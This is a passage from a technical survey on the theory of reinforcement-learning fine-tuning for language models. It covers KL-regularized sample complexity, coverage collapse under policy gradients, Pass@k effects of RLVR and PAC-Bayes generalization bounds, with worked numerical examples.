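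χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that lets DPO do without a separate reward model. Under the mixed penalty, the ratio at the optimum grows only in proportion to 1 + 1/β for rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1 that is 11, up to a constant, compared with a cap of about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

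With n labelled comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of any chosen policy π by at most an amount of order

√( C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The bound depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. For DPO, the data requirement grows with the coverage of the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if training has no reason to end up there.

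The bound has a hidden factor that is exponential in the range of the rewards. This factor comes from the model of human preferences and appears in all earlier work of this kind. The best β depends on C^π, which is unknown in advance, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A β chosen without using C^π still gives a bound, but one that grows in proportion to C^π instead of its square root.

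### Why the KL penalty reduces the number of samples

A learner that can collect new responses during training can do better. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues analyse a scheme with two stages:

1. Draw m prompts from D and one response to each from the reference policy. Observe the rewards, fit a reward function by least squares, and compute the KL-regularized optimum for that estimate.
2. Draw n more prompts and sample responses from this intermediate policy. Refit the reward function on both sets of data, and output the optimum for the new estimate.

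The coverage measure D² compares pairs of candidate reward functions. For each pair, the ratio is their largest squared disagreement on any prompt and response, divided by their average squared disagreement on the reference model's responses. D² is the largest such ratio over all pairs. (This D is a number, not the prompt distribution.) If the reward is a linear function of d features, D² can be as low as order d.

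To come within ε of the best KL-regularized score, the scheme needs a number of samples of order

max(η²D², η/ε) · log N_R

with η = 1/β. N_R is the covering number, which counts how many reward functions it takes to approximate every candidate to a given precision. The first stage has to get the estimated reward within β of the truth at every prompt and response. The intermediate policy then gives no relevant response less than e⁻⁴ times the probability it needs, and coverage drops out of the second stage. With β = 0.5, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are 400 and 2,000, before constants and the logarithm.

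Earlier analyses needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The improvement to 1/ε follows from the identity in the previous section: a policy π̂ falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from π*. Both policies are the reference reweighted by exponentials of a reward, so for a small error Δ on one prompt,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β)

where the variance is over responses. The loss is quadratic in the error. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, overestimating the difference by 0.1 costs about 0.00095, and overestimating it by 0.2 costs about 0.0034, or 3.6 times as much.

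The squared error of a least-squares fit to n samples falls as 1/n, and so does the loss. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. Older proofs discarded the KL terms and bounded the loss by the error itself, which falls only as 1/√n. Without a KL penalty, 1/√n would be the right rate, because the best policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and a small error can make it pick the wrong one.

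Zhao and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, any algorithm needs at least order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N_R samples. The first term is smaller only when ε is below β. At β = 0.001, a common value in practice, the faster rate helps only if the goal is to get within 0.001 of the optimum, and the first stage would also need order 1,000,000 · D² samples.

This makes the result a doubtful explanation of why language models learn from so little reward data. Zhao and colleagues (2025) point to large models that improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples, and suggest that KL regularization partly explains this. Their theory supports this explanation for strong penalties, but much less for the weak penalties in many current training recipes.

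### Online learning without a coverage assumption

The same 2025 paper removes the coverage condition. It measures regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over T rounds of learning. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward function to all the data so far and adds a bonus where reward functions that fit the data still give different values. It then samples its next response from the KL-regularized optimal policy for the reward plus bonus.

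With high probability, the estimate plus the bonus is at least as high as the true reward everywhere. Zhao and colleagues use this to show that each round's expected loss is at most order η times the squared bonus, averaged over the responses the current policy actually gives. The learner is therefore collecting data exactly where its errors matter. Summing over rounds gives a regret of order

η · d_R · log(N_R · T/δ)

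where d_R is the eluder dimension, a measure of how much new prompts and responses can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Standard bounds grow as √T. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, √T grows tenfold, while log T grows by half.

The eluder dimension takes the place of coverage. Even if the reference policy rarely gives a good response, the bonus can lead the learner to one, provided the reward function has enough structure for old observations to help predict the rewards of new responses. Without such structure, the learner has to try each of K actions separately. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that the regret is then of order ηK, up to logarithmic factors of T, and that it returns to a √T rate when the penalty is weak. If every possible response counts as an action, K is too large for this bound to be useful.

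*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) analyzes KL-regularized contextual bandits without any dependence on the eluder dimension. The KL penalty itself produces some exploration. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regularized optimum gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 0.5 this factor is 14%, so a policy with no exploration bonus still tries every response the reference policy would. At β = 0.001 the factor is practically zero.

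### The computational price of poor coverage

These results measure how many reward observations the learner needs. They assume that the learner can sample from any policy of the form π_ref · exp(r/β) by calling what the papers term a planning oracle, and they don't count the computation this takes. For a language model, most of the work is in producing those samples, because a learner may know which features a good proof should have and still be unable to write one.

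Foster and colleagues therefore count the rewards the learner observes separately from the responses it samples from the model. They study policies of the form π_ref · exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β), where φ is a fixed vector of features and θ is learned. Learning θ with φ fixed resembles training only the last layer of a network.

An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs a number of rewards of order d²/ε² however bad the coverage is, but no one knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage must cost something. For sufficiently many features, any algorithm that doesn't query rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses must, in the worst case, draw at least order

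min( C_cov, exp(1/(2β)) )

samples, where C_cov is the worst-case ratio of π* to the reference, and rewards run from 0 to 1.

The proof uses a problem in which one response among many is good, and the learner doesn't know which. The reference policy rarely produces that response, and neither does any other policy in the class unless its θ is close to the right one. The learner can either search over θ, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or sample from the reference policy until the good response appears, which takes about C_cov attempts.

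Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes within a polynomial factor of this limit. It first samples many pairs of responses from the reference, but collects rewards only when the two responses differ in a direction of feature space that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of pairs that need rewards stays small no matter how many responses the algorithm samples. It then fits a reward function, samples new responses in proportion to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), and ignores the estimated reward in directions where the first phase found little data. To draw those samples, it generates responses from the reference and rejects most of them.

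The number of samples the algorithm needs depends on C_cov, but the number of rewards does not. The policy it returns must draw about C_cov samples from the reference to produce a single response, so it isn't an ordinary model. Foster and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid, because algorithms that explore only with ordinary policies from the class cannot, in general, both use few rewards and run fast.

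Working token by token can reduce the number of attempts needed. If a correct response requires ten choices and the reference gets each one right half the time, a whole response succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, but each choice needs only about two. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that replaces the whole-response ratio with a per-token one. It requires the considerable extra assumption that the optimal policy can itself be written as a token-by-token model of the same simple form.

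### How pre-training produces coverage

A base model gets its coverage from learning to predict text. Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text in its corpus. Chen and colleagues ask why this should produce good coverage, since models with lower cross-entropy are not always better starting points for later training.

Bounding coverage by KL divergence gives a very weak guarantee. Let KL be the divergence of the pre-trained model from the distribution behind its data, which is the part of the cross-entropy that training can reduce. Then Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), and the bound guarantees a loss of ε only with on the order of exp(KL/ε) samples. With a divergence of 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Divergence over whole responses also tends to grow with their length, so the guarantee gets worse for long reasoning.

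However, a few rare responses that matter little for coverage can make an average of log ratios very large. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 and the training data contain 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero and the divergence is infinite. Yet the model misses only 0.1% of what the data distribution would produce.

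The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* generalizes this example. Its bound on Cov_N for the best-fitting model falls with more data, does not depend explicitly on response length, and contains a term that shrinks as 1/log N. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The divergence fell steadily over training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N the coverage profile predicted Pass@N better than the divergence did. The task was small and synthetic, and the coverage profile usually can't be measured because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

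The theorem also starts from data that already contain good responses. If 10% of the data distribution's responses to a question are correct, a model that covers the data covers correct answers nearly as well. The theorem gives no reason to expect the model to work out a recipe correctly if nobody in the corpus ever does.

### What the theorems assume about prompts

All of these guarantees are for prompts drawn independently from one distribution, and they measure average success over that distribution. A later section covers how many prompts a training sample needs. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bound with a single prompt, so it does not depend on differences between prompts.

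Coverage describes responses. Suppose again that D contains the rice question but not the flour question. Response coverage is then the same whether the reference policy answers the flour question correctly half the time or never. Measuring coverage separately for the flour question would not show whether training on rice makes a correct answer about flour more likely. A success rate of 0.25, for example, would show only that best-of-16 with a reliable checker would succeed about 99% of the time.

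If prompts share no structure, each has to be learned from scratch. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, under strong regularization, the worst-case loss with n samples is then at least of order

η · S · A · C^π* / n

up to logarithmic factors, for S contexts and A actions. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the data requirement, even with perfect coverage of responses.

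The D² of Zhao and colleagues is a partial exception, because its maximum runs over every prompt in the problem, including those that rarely or never appear in training. If D² is finite, two reward functions that agree on the training prompts must also agree about flour. The theorem assumes this about the set of candidate reward functions rather than proving it. With a linear reward, the assumption fails if a new prompt involves a feature that never varies in the training data, because D² is then infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

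## How coverage changes during training

Reinforcement learning may not preserve the reference policy's coverage of good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy can start with good coverage and end up giving the best response almost no probability, even as its average reward rises.

### The coverage-collapse theorem

The theorem is about REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. REINFORCE moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. To isolate the effect of coverage, the proof assumes exact gradients, with no sampling noise. It also assumes that each response y has its own parameter θ_y, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y).

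There is one prompt. For a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64, the responses are as follows:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε worthless responses, taken together | 0 | 1/2 |

The base model's coverage is 6, so best-of-N finds the best response after six attempts on average.

The gradient for θ_y is π(y) · (r(y) − J), where J is the current average reward. A parameter therefore moves faster if the policy already gives that response often. At ε = 0.001, J starts at 0.499, and the gradient is 0.083 for the best response and 0.166 for the runner-up, because their rewards are almost equal but the runner-up is twice as likely.

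Write p, q and b for the probabilities of the best response, the runner-up and all the worthless responses together. For very small steps, log(p/q) changes at the rate

6εpq + 3εqb − b(q − p)

The first two terms come from the reward gap and favour the best response, while the last favours whichever of the best response and the runner-up is already more likely. At the start, the first two terms add up to 0.0008 and the last is 0.083, so the runner-up becomes more likely relative to the best response.

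Once the runner-up has most of the probability, the other parameters hardly move, because each one's gradient is proportional to its response's own small probability. The runner-up's parameter keeps rising, so the best response loses probability along with the worthless ones, even while the average reward climbs towards 0.997. The best response only starts to catch up when b has fallen to about 6εp, and by then p can be tiny.

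The full theorem allows any learning rate α up to 1/5. Before the policy can settle within ε of the maximum reward, its coverage must pass through a value above e^{1/(4√ε)}/7, and training must take at least e^{1/(4√ε)}/(630α√ε) steps. With α = 0.2, these bounds give:

| ε | Probability of the best response falls below | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no useful bound | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 390 | 680 |
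| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion |

The exponential growth is large only when the target is very precise. A policy that always gives the runner-up also falls only 3ε short of the maximum, so at ε = 0.0001 those 57 billion steps recover a loss of 0.0003.

### Why a penalty to the base model does not prevent it

A strong KL penalty would keep the policy near the base model but also stop it from reaching the target. Huang and colleagues show that getting within ε of the target requires β to be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.0022 at ε = 0.001. With a penalty this weak, if the best response becomes a thousand times less likely than under the base model, its effective reward rises by only about 0.015. The gradient then multiplies this small correction by the response's tiny probability.

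The penalty doesn't specifically preserve the best response either. It is lower for a policy that always gives the runner-up, whose divergence from the base model is log 3 ≈ 1.10, than for one that always gives the best response, whose divergence is log 6 ≈ 1.79.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger reward gap. The second-best response had reward 0.8, there were 100 worthless responses, and the best response started with probability 1/16. With a fixed reference and β ≈ 0.042, REINFORCE went through a long plateau before first reaching an average reward of 0.99 at step 7,364.

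### Resetting the reference

The alternative is to use a strong penalty and keep moving the reference. Huang and colleagues call their general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). Each round has two steps:

1. Set the reference policy to the current policy.
2. Train towards the KL-regularized optimum for that reference, which is proportional to π_t · exp(r/β).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the optimum for each round changes no response's probability by more than a factor of e. The policy therefore stays in a region where the gradient is still informative. As with the ideal updates without a KL penalty, t exact rounds lead to the same policy as one optimization with a fixed KL penalty of β/t towards the base model. The best response never loses probability from one round to the next, and the average reward after t rounds is at most β · log C / t below the maximum, where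 C is the base model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, about 1,800 rounds are enough to bring the average reward within 0.001 of the maximum.

In the simulation, resetting the reference every 100 gradient steps brought the average reward to 0.99 after 2,911 steps. Resetting it every 10 steps did so after 520.

Real training can't solve each round exactly. A second theorem allows for small errors and guarantees that, on most prompts, every policy along the way gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model. But the errors must be extremely small. For C = 6, β = 1 and ε = 0.001, the theorem requires about 2,500 rounds, each ending within a divergence of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ from its optimum. The guarantee then holds for at least 83% of prompts.

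Huang and colleagues show that an actual algorithm can meet such a tolerance when the policy is softmax-linear, meaning that training adjusts the weights on fixed features, and the reward is linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, the number of steps needed by simplified versions of PPO and of the method behind the Kimi models is polynomial in C and 1/ε. For the PPO variant without clipping, the number is of order 1/ε³ on the constructed example. At ε = 0.001 that is a billion before constants and logarithms, far more than the 680-step lower bound for REINFORCE. The proofs therefore establish an advantage for resets only at very small ε, and the simulation is better evidence for ordinary levels of accuracy.

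Several training recipes already change the reference policy during training. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset it periodically, while Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the current policy as the reference for each update. However, many implementations take only one to four gradient steps per batch, whereas the theory favours solving each round's optimization problem more accurately.

Resets also weaken the protection that a fixed reference gives against flaws in the reward model. The effective penalty, β/t, shrinks with every round, so nothing in the reset scheme keeps the policy near the original model.

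The theorem applies less directly to RLVR than to the graded scores of RLHF, because its example requires a response that is almost as good as the best one. With a binary reward and a single prompt, the average reward is the success probability, so coverage cannot worsen while the reward rises. When an RLVR model loses coverage, the cause has to be something the theorem leaves out, such as noisy gradient estimates or parameters shared across prompts.

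### Does RLVR extend what a model can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher Pass@1, but the base models overtook them on Pass@k as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model quicker to find answers it could already reach, but able to solve fewer problems overall.

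Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Pass@k rose on many tasks, including some on which the starting model had failed in every sample. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and coverage did not expand on some mathematics benchmarks. As Huang and colleagues note, *ProRL* resets the reference model because the penalty for diverging from a fixed one could dominate the loss and slow learning. But *ProRL* also trained for longer and on a broader mix of problems, so its results do not isolate the effect of the resets.

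In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns under one set-up. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. They then sampled 1,024 responses to every test question.

The table gives percentages before and after training. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, and BoxNet is a set of planning puzzles about moving boxes to targets.

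| Benchmark | Qwen Pass@1 | Qwen Pass@1024 | Gemma Pass@1 | Gemma Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
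| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Pass@1024 fell in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in five. The training data also affected the results. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training set, its Pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but its Pass@1024 fell to 60.5%, below the base model's. On BoxNet, the same mixture raised Pass@1024 to 67%.

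Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can move in opposite directions because they depend on different questions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, which a model solves with probabilities 0.5 and 0.003. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0003, Pass@1 rises from 25% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from 98% to 63%. With 1,024 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first question both before and after training, so the drop comes from the second. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model of reasoning strategies. Coverage at N attempts falls if training suppresses the valid strategies on enough of the questions that the base model could solve within N attempts, and rises if training raises the probability of success well above 1/N on enough of the questions that the base model rarely solved.

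Gemma's BoxNet results show the opposite tradeoff. After training, Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct responses on the 16 puzzles it could solve both before and after, and gained only 1,011 on 14 newly solved puzzles. Pass@1 therefore fell while Pass@1024 nearly doubled.

### Why the results differ

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the conflicting findings to the balance between learning hard problems and forgetting easy ones. They pre-trained a small image classifier on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then fine-tuned it using GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right label. Coverage shrank when fine-tuning started from the pre-trained model but not when it started from a random initialization. Fine-tuning on the rare classes raised Pass@k at first, but Pass@k later fell as the classifier forgot the common classes.

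On this account, a base model that does badly in a domain has little to forget there, so gains on hard problems raise Pass@k. In a domain the model already knows well, forgetting can offset those gains. The results on BoxNet and MATH500 fit this account. The AIME 2025 results don't, because Gemma started with lower coverage than Qwen, yet Gemma's coverage fell and Qwen's rose.

The AIME changes are too small to be conclusive. Qwen's changes come from two questions in each 30-question set. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one question three times in 1,024 attempts and another once, and the trained model solved neither. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved one question 24 times and another once, while the base model solved neither. Cheng and colleagues tested each set's change for significance and got p = 0.5 both times. Qwen's gain on BoxNet is more convincing because the trained model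 was ahead at every budget they report, from one attempt to 1,024.

Pass@1024 also counts correct answers reached by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A language model doesn't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in 1,024 is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between base and trained models.

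### What zero successes can show

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success probability p is about 3/n, which comes from setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05. For 1,024 attempts, the bound is 0.29%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail all 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million straight failures.

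More samples lower the bound but never bring it to zero. An ordinary softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response also has positive probability, but the sampling procedure can still exclude some responses. Cheng and colleagues sampled each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability was at least 95%. A solution that needs a token outside that set will never appear under these settings, even though the model gives it some probability.

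The same problem arises with new solution methods. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label the strategy in each of 16 responses per question, for 240 questions. After training, the average number of strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of its responses followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 10% of the time has a 19% chance of being absent from 16 samples. In one coding example, 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, and none of the base model's did. Half of the base model's responses to another question used binary search, so the base model could already use the method.

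Finite samples can still show a large change in how likely a model is to find a solution. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 of 1,024 after. The base model may have been able to solve the puzzle, but with 95% confidence its success rate was below 0.29%, so training raised the rate at least 250-fold.

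## Guarantees for new prompts from the training distribution

A generalization bound limits how far a model's average reward on its training prompts can exceed its average reward over the distribution D. Such bounds usually assume that training and test prompts are independent draws from D. They therefore cover a type of prompt, such as questions about flour, only if D sometimes produces it, and even then they limit only the gap in average reward, not the gap for that type.

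*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for RLVR and computes it for a model with 4 billion parameters. A bound is non-vacuous if it rules something out. A guarantee that accuracy is at least −20% would be vacuous, because accuracy can't be negative.

### Two sampling errors

Suppose a developer scores a model on m prompts with n responses each. The average can be too high because the m prompts happen to be easier than D as a whole, or because the sampled responses happen to be lucky. Zhu and colleagues call these the extrinsic and the intrinsic error. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same split and also express it through variances:

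variance of the average = (variance between prompts)/m + (average variance within a prompt)/(mn)

Only the second term shrinks when n grows. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. The variance between prompts is 0.16 and the variance within a prompt is 0.09. With 100 prompts and 16 responses each, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. Sampling unlimited responses to the same 100 prompts would only reduce it to 4.0, while sampling one response to each of 1,600 different prompts would reduce it to 1.25.

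If every response takes the same amount of compute, Tang and colleagues' bound is tightest with one response per prompt. If processing a new prompt takes c times as much compute as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is about c^(2/3), which is 4 when c is 8. These numbers apply to measuring a policy; GRPO still needs several responses per prompt for training.

### The Gumbel-max step

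Standard bounds apply when many candidate models are evaluated on the same fixed random sample. Here each candidate generates its own responses, so part of the sample depends on the candidate. Zhu and colleagues remove this dependence with the Gumbel-max trick. For each position in the response, they draw an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the token's log probability, and choose the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it.

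Suppose the first number in the answer to the rice question is either "75", with probability 0.3, or "120", with probability 0.7. If the random numbers are −0.2 and 0.5, adding them to the log-probabilities gives totals of −1.40 and 0.14, so the model writes "120", which has the higher total. If training raises the probability of "75" to 0.71, the same random numbers give −0.54 and −0.74, and the model writes "75".

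A response is now a deterministic function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model's weights. In the proof, we can therefore draw the prompts and random numbers first and then compare every possible model on them. The model can still generate text by ordinary sampling, which has the same distribution.

### Paying for the update in bits

By Hoeffding's inequality, if a model is fixed in advance, the average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²). But training picks a model because it does well on the training prompts, so the inequality has to hold simultaneously for every model that training could have picked.

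Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the allowed failure probability δ among all possible weight updates. An update's share halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the main part of the bound. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, which charges a model according to how improbable it was under a prior chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

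true average reward ≥ measured average reward − Δ · (1 + 1/√n) · √( [C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)] / (2m) )

where Δ is the range of the reward and C is the size of the update in bits. The term 2 log C pays for marking where the description ends. In the first bracket, the 1 comes from sampling prompts and the 1/√n from sampling responses.

Take 10,000 prompts, 16 responses each, a reward range of 1 and δ = 0.05. For a 100-bit update, the terms under the root are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 has a square root of 0.064, and multiplying by 1.25 gives a gap of 0.080. The same update with other sample sizes gives:

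| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.128 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.064 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 160,000 | 0.048 |
| 160,000 | 1 | 160,000 | 0.032 |

No number of responses brings the gap for 10,000 prompts below 0.064.

Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An uncompressed adapter with 10 million 16-bit parameters takes 160 million bits, for which the formula gives a gap of about 93 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With these 10,000 prompts, the gap falls below 1 only if the update fits into about 18,400 bits, or 1,150 16-bit parameters.

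The size of the update matters because a large one could memorize the answers. With 160 million bits for 10,000 prompts, the adapter has room for about 2,000 characters per prompt, enough to store a full answer. A 100-bit update can store the answers to at most 100 yes-or-no questions, so if it does well on 10,000 prompts, it must rely on something they share.

### Compressing what training learned

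The bound depends on the final model and not on how it was found, so Zhu and colleagues could search with a large adapter and still get a bound based on the size of a small one. They first trained a teacher with RLVR, using Qwen3.5-4B and a standard rank-64 low-rank adapter (LoRA). They then used on-policy distillation, which trains a student to match the teacher's token probabilities on responses the student generates. The student's adapter had 3,984 trainable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values.

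They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL, where the model turns a plain-language question into a database query. The last column gives the result of their formula for the reported sizes, including 2.2 points for estimating each student's accuracy from 4,096 of the prompts, with 64 responses to each.

| Domain | Prompts | Size of update (bits) | Largest gap (percentage points) |
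|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small adapter directly with RLVR, instead of distilling a teacher into it, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average. A standard LoRA adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

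The base model scored only about 5% on the text-to-SQL task, and the guarantee for the student was roughly 50 points higher. Some of this gain may come from learning the output format, because the scoring program accepts a query only inside a particular tag.

### What the bound adds to a held-out test

Most of the prompts in these calculations were not used in training. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 prompts per domain, which is under 6% of the total in mathematics. The theorem still holds because it requires only independent prompts and an estimate of the model's score on them. But with m = 25,600, the gap for the mathematics student would be about 36 points instead of 11.

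The unused prompts could also have served as an ordinary test set. A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues covers a model chosen independently of the evaluation prompts. In that case, the terms with C disappear:

largest gap = Δ · (1 + 1/√n) · √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

With 4,096 held-out prompts and 64 responses to each, this is 2.4 points, regardless of the adapter's size. Using the held-out prompts to choose among saved checkpoints loosens the guarantee only slightly. In the PAC-Bayes bound of Tang and colleagues, choosing the best of 100 checkpoints adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 under the root, as much as about seven bits of update would add.

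So a developer who can set aside a few thousand prompts with reliable answers gets a better guarantee from testing on them than from the compression bound. The compression result is more useful as an explanation. Much of what these models learned from RLVR fits into fewer than 8,000 bits, far too few to store answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. This explanation applies only to the students, because the bound is uninformative for the teachers, whose adapters were on average almost 15,000 times less compressible.

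Either guarantee also depends on what counts as an independent draw. The text-to-SQL questions cover 16,583 databases, with about 153 questions per database. The 6-point gap therefore applies to new questions about the same pool of databases. If the databases were the independent draws, m would be 16,583 and the error from sampling prompts alone could reach about 41 points.

### Labelled prompts from another domain

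The held-out theorem applies to any target distribution, not just D, as long as that distribution can supply prompts with checkable answers. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three domains, which gave twelve pairs of student and test domain.

The guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's in nine of the twelve cross-domain cases. Mathematics was the best training domain. Training on it helped on all three other domains, and the guarantee on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. Mathematics was also the hardest target. The student trained on text-to-SQL had a guarantee on mathematics 4 points below the base model's accuracy, but about 2.4 of those points were the margin for sampling, so the measured drop was only about 1.6 points. No student trained on another domain had a guarantee above 13% on text-to-SQL.

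These are measurements with error bars. The theorem does not predict that training on mathematics would improve performance on general knowledge, or that training on SQL would slightly hurt performance on mathematics.

### The two prompt samples in RLHF

RLHF uses one sample of prompts to fit the reward model and another to train the policy. The two samples can come from different distributions, and adding prompts to one can't make up for having too few in the other.

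The bound of Tang and colleagues on the reward model's error has the same form as the Cauchy–Schwarz bound in the section on coverage, with an extra factor for the difference between D and the distribution of labelled prompts, D_label (in their notation, ρ_label):

reward error ≤ (prompt factor) · (response factor) · (root mean squared error on the labelled data)

The response factor is the square root of the averaged coverage ratio C^π, taken at the worst prompt. The prompt factor compares the two prompt distributions:

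prompt factor = √( E_{x∼D_label} [ (D(x)/D_label(x))² ] )

Suppose recipes make up 10% of the labeled prompts but 50% of the policy's prompts, and the two distributions otherwise match. The ratio is 5 for recipes and 0.56 for everything else, so the prompt factor is 1.67. With a response factor of 2 and a root mean squared error of 0.1, the average reward could be wrong by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the labelers saw no recipes, the factor is infinite. Training the policy on more recipes would not help, because the scores would still come from a reward model trained without any.

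The KL penalty adds a further error. Its log ratio has no upper limit, but the proof requires one, so Tang and colleagues clip the log ratio. Clipping changes the objective, and more data doesn't remove the resulting error. With 10,000 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, their bound is tightest when clipping affects about 3.7% of responses.

### A stability bound for training the policy

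Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyze only the prompts used to train the policy. They assume that the true reward of every response is known, so their sample size is the number of training prompts, not preference labels. With m training prompts (n in the paper), the trained policy falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

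The method is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the policy's score on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced and the policy is retrained. If the change is always small, no single prompt has much influence, and the score on the training prompts is a fair estimate of the score on new ones.

The reward has to be linear in fixed features, r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), and the policy has the form π_ref · exp(θ·φ), with the rewards rescaled so that β = 1. The gradient of the objective on the training prompts is then

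V(θ) · (θ* − θ)

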